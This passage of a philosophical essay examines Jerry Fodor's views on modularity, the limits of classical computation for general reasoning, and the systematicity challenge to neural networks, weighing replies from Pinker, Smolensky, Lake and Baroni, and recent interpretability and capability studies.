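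This is good evidence for two of Fodor's nine features, a special domain and dedicated circuits. It is much weaker evidence for encapsulation, because a scanner shows where the brain is active, not what information reaches the network. The network also works when people produce language, which fits Chomsky's objection that knowledge of a language can't belong to a perceptual system alone.

David Lobina, in his review for Inference, thinks the lasting lesson of *The Modularity of Mind* is about method. The dispute over darkened rooms supports his view, because Firestone and Scholl and their critics are all asking Fodor's central question of what information a mental system can use.

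### A few modules or many?

Fodor held that the mind has only a few modules, which handle the senses and language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* notes that his work on modules was especially influential among evolutionary psychologists, who explain mental abilities as adaptations to our ancestors' problems. Many of them came to believe that thought itself is modular too, a view called massive modularity. John Collins, reviewing Fodor's 2000 book, jokingly compares such a mind to a Swiss army knife with a tool for each ancestral problem.

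The philosopher Peter Carruthers defends a version of this view. In an *Author's Response* to his critics, he proposes that there are many modules for conceptual thought and that sentences of natural language combine their outputs. He offers this as a partial explanation of how a mind made of modules can think flexibly.

Fodor also put Pinker in this camp, but Pinker says he doesn't belong there. Pinker proposes perhaps two dozen mental faculties, which deal with things like number, living things, other minds, fear and jealousy. He thinks that number is modest compared with the 50,000 innate concepts Fodor was willing to consider. The faculties also needn't be encapsulated. Each favours some kinds of information but can use others.

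Fodor's main objection was that specialized modules need something to send them the right inputs. Suppose the mind has a module for catching cheats in social exchanges. Something must first recognize that a situation is a social exchange, and recognizing this may depend on almost anything the person knows. Pinker answers that simple cues often suffice. A 1944 study by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed that people automatically see moving shapes as helping or hurting one another. Where such cues are missing, Pinker argues, one faculty can pass its results to another.

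This answer to Fodor works for a shove in the street, but less well for a clause in a contract. Giving up encapsulation also leaves Pinker with the problem of relevance. Fodor agreed that encapsulated modules would solve it, because each would consider only its own information. A faculty that merely favours certain information must sometimes use other information, and Pinker still has to explain how it determines when to do so.

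### Why Fodor doubted that general reasoning is classical computation

Fodor thought that ordinary belief shares two properties with scientific reasoning. The first is isotropy, meaning that anything a person knows may turn out to be relevant to anything else. He called the second "Quinean", after W. V. Quine, who wrote that our beliefs face experience "only as a corporate body". When an experiment fails, a chemist may give up the hypothesis, suspect the thermometer, or question some background belief. The best choice depends on which change would leave her beliefs as a whole simplest and least disturbed.

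Pinker quotes Fodor's example of the thought that there will be no wind tomorrow, which complicates your plans if you meant to sail to Chicago but not if you meant to drive. The thought has the same form in both cases. A classical computation operates only on the form of the symbols it is processing, so how much the thought complicates your plans can't be determined from the thought alone, because it depends on what else you believe and intend.

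Pinker is unimpressed, saying that even the stupidest program would check the wind before sailing and not before driving. But someone has already specified in that program that wind matters to sailing, and Fodor was worried about connections that nobody has listed. For example, a calm day also matters to someone driving to Chicago to watch a yacht race.

Fodor considered two solutions. A computer could take in all its beliefs at every step, so that their form would include everything relevant, but no mind could process so much each time. Or it could use rules of thumb, much as an investor unsure whether to buy potato futures might do what Jones advises. But how far to trust Jones depends on what else the investor knows about Jones and the context, so the original problem returns. Fodor doubted that any theory then available would explain "abduction", his word for reasoning to the best explanation.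 He advised cognitive scientists to leave it alone until someone had a good idea.

It isn't clear how strong a claim Fodor intended to make about the limits of computation. Pinker notes that he might have meant that no Turing machine could reason as people do, or only that none could do it quickly enough. Rey presents it as the second claim, that the computation would be intractable. The difference matters once machines seem to reason as people do.

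### Pinker's reply and the philosophers'

Pinker complained that Fodor held human reasoning to too high a standard. Fodor took many of his examples from the history of science, such as the discovery that metals need not be solid. Thousands of scientists produced those results over centuries, using instruments and journals and making many mistakes. One person thinking for a few seconds does much worse. People buy shares because a brother-in-law recommends them, as we would expect if they relied on rough rules of thumb.

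Fodor anticipated the objection, but replied only that human cognition can't have changed radically a few hundred years ago. Pinker calls this a non sequitur, because his own contrast was between one mind and a whole scientific community. Pinker is right, but the problem remains. Even if people are unreliable, they often think of the one relevant fact among all the things they know without searching through the rest, and that still needs explaining.

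Pinker also argued that local steps can have global results. He describes a network for seeing a Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two positions. Each unit stands for one small interpretation, such as "corner A is closer than corner B". Units for compatible interpretations strengthen each other, and units for incompatible ones weaken each other. The network settles on one consistent cube, though no unit has information about the whole cube. A larger network might do the same for beliefs. The thought of liquid mercury could call up water, which is liquid only at certain temperatures, and so suggest that a metal might be liquid too.

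The network in Pinker's example only had to handle the eight corners of a cube, and someone had to set up the links between its units. In 2005 nobody could build such a network for everything a person knows. Pinker claimed only, and correctly, that Fodor had failed to show it was impossible.

Ludwig and Schneider (2008) argue in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind* that Fodor's argument is self-defeating if he meant it to rule out classical computation in principle. In *The Central System as a Computational Engine*, Schneider accepts that finding what is relevant is a serious research problem but denies that it makes general reasoning non-computational. She looks for a solution in global workspace theory, which holds that a specialized system in the brain shares information by broadcasting it to all the others.

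### What Fodor said about neural networks

Fodor thought neural networks were no help with the limits he saw in computation, even though they don't compute on sentence-like symbols. According to Pinker, he called connectionism "simply hopeless". One reason was the objection he and Pylyshyn had made in 1988, that networks handle the structure of thoughts badly.

Another of Fodor's doubts about networks concerned general reasoning, where the same belief can be central to one theory and marginal in another. In the networks he had in mind, a belief was a unit with its own fixed connections, so it couldn't change in importance and remain the same belief. According to CogSci Summaries, the philosopher Marcello Guarini replied that a network can represent a proposition as a pattern of activity across all its units, though he admitted that this didn't show networks could do global reasoning on a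 large scale. Fodor had also objected that a person's entire set of beliefs is too big to model, and Guarini answered that researchers were only modelling particular subjects.

That was a fair answer at the time, but it no longer describes the leading networks. Developers train large language models on text about nearly every subject, so these models provide a test of Fodor's doubts that Guarini's examples couldn't.

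### Has AI borne him out?

Rey wrote in 2018 that Fodor and many others thought the limits of artificial intelligence had borne out Fodor's argument. He compared Fodor to Descartes, who predicted that machines might solve many particular problems but would lack the "universal" reason of people. This was a reasonable view in 2018, when AI programs that could beat the best human players at Go could do little else.

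It is much harder to say now. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures tasks by how long they would take a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. On METR's original set of tasks, that length doubled about every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added tasks that would take people far longer and found that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Long tasks of this kind are a fair test of isotropy, because a fault in a large program may come from almost anywhere in it, or from something about the outside world that the programmer forgot, and nobody tells the model what is relevant.

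Models have made similar gains in mathematics. In both fields a computer can check answers, so developers can train a model by rewarding correct ones. Checking a formal proof is the kind of task Fodor thought classical computation was good at, since each step follows from the form of the ones before. But finding a proof requires choosing, from everything known in mathematics, the ideas that will help.

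Success in programming and mathematics is better evidence about isotropy than about the Quinean side of Fodor's argument, because a proof is right or wrong and a program usually works or doesn't. There is no such check on judging how simple and plausible a whole set of beliefs is, and models do less well at tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But newer models are "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar", so these weaknesses may not support Fodor's case for long.

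On one reading, machines now do much of what Fodor doubted they could. Language models run on ordinary digital computers, and each step those computers take is local and depends only on form. If he meant that no such machine could find what is relevant in a large body of knowledge, he was wrong. He was also too quick to say that no theory anyone had heard of would help, because neural networks were well known in 2000 and he had dismissed them.

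On the other reading, the machines succeed by means Fodor wasn't discussing. He was criticizing computation directly on symbols, whereas a language model, as Chalmers pointed out, computes on numbers that mostly mean nothing on their own. The model recalculates the numbers for each word using those for all the earlier words in the text, so the effect of "no wind tomorrow" can vary with everything that came before it. Fodor said the effect of a classical symbol couldn't vary in this way. On this reading, his narrower claim that classical computation isn't enough for general reasoning still stands.

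The two readings are compatible, because the first concerns what the hardware can do and the second concerns the level at which thoughts have meaning. Neither explains how people reason. If the first is right, a mechanical process can find what matters, but a person learns to do it from a tiny fraction of the text that a model trains on, and METR's figures don't show how. The second is awkward for Fodor's own theory. If the brain judges relevance roughly as a network does, it isn't obvious what sentences in an inner language would be for. Perhaps they carry the thoughts while some other process selects which ones come to mind. Fodor never described such a process, and the success of language models doesn't show that the brain has one.

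## How is his argument used in the debate over neural networks and symbols?

In 1988, Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made an argument that targeted neural networks alone. AI researchers are still trying to answer it, and some say they have succeeded. Fodor's doubt that computation could explain general reasoning, by contrast, applied to his own theory as well as its rivals.

### The 1988 argument

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn contrasted knowing a language with memorizing a phrase book. Someone with a phrase book could learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. A real speaker who can say one can say the other, and Fodor and Pylyshyn held that thought is systematic in the same way. They were prepared to bet that most animal minds are too, so that if you can teach an animal to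 pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, you can also teach it to pick the one in which the triangle is larger.

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, explain the argument with the sentence "Ann introduced Bill to Claire". A symbolic system represents this as I(a, b, c), where I stands for introducing and the letters stand for the three people. A system that can build this formula from the four symbols and a rule for combining them can also build I(b, c, a), "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". Similarly, the inference step that replaces Ann with "someone" works equally well on Bill or Claire.

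A network need not have any part that stands for Ann. It could have one pattern of activity for the whole sentence and an unrelated pattern for the sentence with the names swapped. Having parts isn't enough if they are the wrong ones. Fodor and Pylyshyn discuss a proposal by Geoffrey Hinton to use features such as "John as the one who loves". "John as the one who is loved" would then be a separate feature, no more related to the first than to "has a handle", so a network could have one and lack the other.

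Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that connectionism doesn't explain why every mind should be systematic, though they didn't deny that someone could build a network that behaves systematically. *Systematicity redux*, a later paper on the argument, summarizes the dilemma this creates for connectionists. If networks can't explain systematicity, connectionism fails as a theory of thought. If they explain it by implementing a language of thought, connectionism isn't an alternative to Fodor's theory, just as a theory of molecules isn't an alternative to geology.

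### Smolensky's answer and Aizawa's objection

Paul Smolensky, a leading connectionist, accepted that networks had to explain systematicity and proposed a way for them to do it. Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, gives each role in a structure its own pattern of numbers, and does the same for each thing that can fill a role. The network binds the two by multiplying every number in one pattern by every number in the other. If Ann is (2, 1) and the role of introducer is (1, 3, 0), then Ann as introducer is (2, 6, 0, 1, 3, 0). The network does this for Bill and Claire in their roles too, and adds up the three results:

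Ann ⊗ introducer + Bill ⊗ person introduced + Claire ⊗ recipient

The sum is a single pattern spread over all the units. As long as no role's pattern is a mixture of the others, a simple calculation recovers who fills each role. Ann's pattern is the same whether she makes the introduction or receives it, so a network that can represent one sentence has what it needs to represent the other.

Fodor (1997) argued in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* that Smolensky's solution, in the words of his subtitle, "still doesn't work". He and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin had complained that connectionism is "absolutely indifferent" between systematic and unsystematic networks. Smolensky's networks are systematic because he designed them to bind roles to fillers, but another connectionist could design one that isn't. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*,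 thought the original argument was itself flawed because it underestimated how much a network changes when patterns across many units, rather than single units, represent things.

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa argued that Fodor's objection to neural networks also applies to Fodor's own theory. Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, give his example of a Turing machine with symbols for John, Mary, Jane and a few verbs. Its program lets it write "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". The machine builds sentences out of meaningful parts, as Fodor's theory requires, but it isn't systematic. So a symbolic theory also needs an extra assumption to rule such machines out. Aizawa compared this to Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre. Ptolemy could explain why Mercury and Venus never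 appear opposite the Sun only by adding a rule that tied their motion to the Sun's, whereas in Copernicus's system this follows from the arrangement of the planets around the Sun.

Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that symbolic systems are systematic "by default". One can build a symbolic system with gaps only by adding a restriction, such as a rule that only Ann may do the introducing. This reply is fair, but it weakens Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. They wanted systematicity to follow from the mind being a symbolic system, but now it follows only if the mind is the simplest kind of symbolic system, one without such restrictions.

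Networks might also become systematic because that is simpler. A thousand names can make a billion sentences of the form "Ann introduced Bill to Claire", and a network could hardly store each one separately. Training might therefore push it towards reusable parts. Researchers can test whether this happens.

### Lake and Baroni's network

Lake and Baroni wrote in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Nature, 2023) that they had "successfully" addressed Fodor's challenge. They tested people and a network on the same invented language. Some of its words stand for coloured circles, so "dax" might mean red and "lug" blue, and others are instructions. "Dax fep" means red three times, because "fep" triples the word before it, and "dax kiki lug" means blue then red, because "kiki" swaps what comes before and after it. One colour word appears in the examples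 only by itself, and the test is whether the learner can combine it with the instructions.

Lake and Baroni's method, meta-learning for compositionality, trains an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They trained it on 100,000 small languages of this sort, each with its own rules. For each language, the network received some examples and a question together, and training adjusted its connections based on its answer. Lake and Baroni then fixed the connections and tested the network on a new language.

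Lake and Baroni used results from 25 people, who saw 14 examples and answered 10 questions. These people gave the answer the rules require 80.7% of the time. The network scored 82.4% when Lake and Baroni sampled its answers according to the probabilities it gave them. Their best network scored 100% when they took its most probable answer each time. The network also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as giving one circle for each word, but the resemblance is less impressive because Lake and Baroni had put such mistakes into its training at about the rate people made them.

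Lake and Baroni reported limits to their method, meta-learning. On two standard tests, SCAN and COGS, networks trained this way had error rates below 1% when they had to use words in new combinations. The networks got everything wrong when they had to produce longer outputs than in training, or interpret new and more complex sentence structures. Lake and Baroni concluded that meta-learning doesn't enable a standard network to handle tasks outside the range it has practised. They also said that nobody learns to combine words by practising on thousands of artificial grammars, though children may improve through more ordinary practice.

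*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports a similar success. Networks trained on many tasks handled combinations of colours and animals that were missing from their examples. Like people, they did better when the examples were grouped in blocks than when they were mixed.

### The re-tests

Goodale and Mascarenhas retested the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct answers, so its mistakes can't be imitations of human ones. They generated 100 random questions in the original test language and tried each with every pairing of words and colours. The network was always right on 51 questions, sometimes right on 24 and always wrong on 25.

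Some of the failures closely resemble the gaps that Fodor and Pylyshyn described. Suppose that blue is the colour whose word appears only by itself in the examples. The network could handle "blue surround blue after blue thrice", but often failed when the first word was "red". The right answer is then three blues followed by red, blue, red, and the network gave it in 46% of cases. It shouldn't matter which colour is held out in this way, but accuracy on this question was 62% for green and 16% for yellow.

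In an email exchange with Goodale and Mascarenhas, Lake suggested shuffling the examples in case the network was reacting to one particular order. Shuffling raised accuracy from 46% to 64%, or from 70% to 86% if one also accepts a second possible reading of the question. Goodale and Mascarenhas take the improvement as further evidence that the network is fragile, since the order of the examples shouldn't matter either.

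They also changed the instruction "thrice" so that it repeated a colour some other number of times. In training, every instruction had produced between two and eight circles. The network could not learn to repeat a colour nine times, or even once, which only requires leaving the colour as it is. When they trained a new network without rules of length four, it couldn't reliably handle that length, even though its training had included lengths three and five.

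The failures at one and nine confirm a limit Lake and Baroni had already admitted. The 25 questions the network always got wrong are more damaging, because they use the same rules and the same examples as the original test. But Goodale and Mascarenhas didn't test people on the new questions. They strongly suspect people would do better, and they are probably right, though people got about a fifth of the original questions wrong.

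Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, checked how new the test languages were. In 179 of the 200 languages that Lake and Baroni had set aside for validation, the combination of rules had already occurred in training, with only the words and colours changed. High scores on these could therefore come partly from memory. In the three languages where the network did worst, it answered 41%, 52% and 54% of questions correctly. In one of them it confused the words for "twice" and "thrice". The only example of "twice" showed a circle tripled and then doubled, making six. Other examples made the meaning of "thrice" clear, so a careful reader could have worked out what "twice" meant.

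Woydt and colleagues seem to have used the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had trained to make human-like mistakes. That would explain some of the errors but not a score of 41%, since only about a fifth of the answers in training were mistakes.

### Systematic behaviour and systematic representations

Goodale and Mascarenhas say that Lake and Baroni's network wouldn't have met the challenge even if it had passed every one of these tests. They imagine a language with only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, where R is some relation. A mind could store the four as a list and behave perfectly, but the list wouldn't explain why every speaker has all four sentences and never just three.

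Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, think that much of the dispute comes from confusing systematic behaviour with systematic representations. A system's behaviour is systematic if it gives the right answers for new combinations. Its representations are systematic if it builds them from reusable parts and processes them according to their structure. Fodor and Pylyshyn were arguing about representations, but most tests AI researchers use measure only behaviour.

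A system may perform well by using shortcuts, or perform badly because it fails to use the right representations even though it has them, much as a distracted child may fail a test of something she understands. The design of a test can also mislead. When researchers removed irrelevant symbols and a few other quirks from the answers that the COGS test required, the same kinds of network did much better on new sentence structures, though the meanings they had to work out were unchanged.

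The two sides are therefore arguing about different things. Lake and Baroni answer a question about explanation with test scores. Goodale and Mascarenhas point this out, but most of their own evidence is also scores, and low scores can't show that a network lacks structured representations. Lake and Baroni could also fairly say that Fodor and Pylyshyn's evidence about people was behavioural, since nobody had found symbols by looking inside the brain. If what people can say and understand is evidence that they have structured representations, the same behaviour should be some evidence that a network has them. Researchers also have the advantage of being able to look inside a network.

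The findings are mixed, according to Vegner and colleagues. Some large language models use particular patterns of numbers to mark which things belong together, which is roughly what Smolensky proposed. However, a transformer trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan was excellent at predicting the next turn, but the map researchers reconstructed from it contained impossible roads, and its routes often failed when they forced a detour. In another experiment, researchers could read the right underlying variables from a network's activity, but the network didn't use them on unfamiliar problems.

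### Is the dilemma false?

The philosopher Raphaël Millière thinks that neural networks can escape the dilemma. In a talk described by the Australian National University, he argues that modern networks use "fuzzy variable binding" to combine structured representations without merely running a symbolic program. A classical computer stores a value at an address, and the two are either linked or not. In a transformer, a mechanism called attention determines how much each word's representation draws on the others, so links can vary in strength.

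Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) showed how a network can learn to do this in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* They trained a small transformer on 450,000 short programs. Each contained lines such as "k = 2", "j = k" and "w = j", mixed with irrelevant ones, and ended with a query for the value of one letter, which could take up to four steps to find. At first the network guessed digits and was right about 12% of the time. It then learned to pick a number from the first or second line, which was often correct because of how the programs were made, and its accuracy reached 56%. Later it began to follow the chain of letters, and its accuracy on new programs rose above 99.9%.

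To find out how the network did this, Wu and colleagues ran it on two programs that differed only in the number at the start of the chain. They copied part of the network's internal activity from one run into the other and checked whether the answer changed to match. By repeating this at different places, they traced the number from line to line along the chain. They also found separate groups of internal dimensions for numbers and for letters. Swapping only the number dimensions had the expected effect 92% of the time, and swapping only the letter dimensions 87%. This is much better evidence of structure than a test score because it shows that the network uses the structure to get its answers.

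The experiment counts against the claim that networks can handle structure only if someone builds symbols into them. Whether it refutes the dilemma is less clear. Wu and colleagues compare what the network learned to a computer's addressable memory, and Fodor could have replied that it had simply learned to implement a symbolic system. But when the answer is on the first line, the network still mostly uses its old shortcut of taking the number from there without following the chain, which isn't how the equivalent symbolic program works. That fits Chalmers's view that a network can handle structure without merely implementing a symbolic system. However, the test programs came from the same generator as the training programs, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would work on chains of five or six steps.

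### What people use the argument for

Lake and Baroni treat the 1988 argument as a test that a good enough network could pass. This has produced useful experiments, but it changes the question, because Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know what explains human thought. A network may pass the test by means that people don't use.

Other researchers treat the argument as a reason to add symbols to AI. Woydt and colleagues favour hybrid systems that combine networks with symbolic methods, and want models that can check and correct the rules they have inferred. Eponon and colleagues propose a design with separate parts for reasoning, identity and memory, and regard most of the recent improvements to language models as patches, like Ptolemy's epicycles. Such designs may be useful, but the 1988 paper doesn't show that engineers need them. There, Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could implement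 a symbolic system, and an engineer has no reason to object if a network does so.

The computer scientist Walid Saba uses Fodor's argument to doubt that anyone can explain what a network does. If a network blends the parts of a thought into one set of numbers, it may be impossible to recover the parts and say how they led to the answer. Millière concludes instead that networks needn't be black boxes, and his experiment with Wu and Geiger supports him for at least one small network. Smolensky's method also shows that blended parts can sometimes be recovered. Neither result shows that researchers could explain a large language model in the same detail.

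Eponon and colleagues say that the failures they describe affect current AI in general and that larger models won't fix them. Their evidence doesn't support so broad a claim. For example, they cite the SCAN benchmark, but Lake and Baroni's method nearly eliminated errors on the parts that test new combinations of words. It didn't do so on the part that tests longer outputs.

The re-tests can't support the claim either. Lake and Baroni's network has about 1.4 million adjustable numbers and a vocabulary of eight invented words, whereas leading language models are vastly larger and train on text about almost everything. Goodale and Mascarenhas mention one large model, GPT-4, which scored 58% on Lake and Baroni's task, but that result is from 2023, and 2026 models can do much that GPT-4 couldn't. Even a perfect score from a newer model would be hard to interpret because, as Vegner and colleagues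 point out, outsiders don't know which combinations were in its training data.
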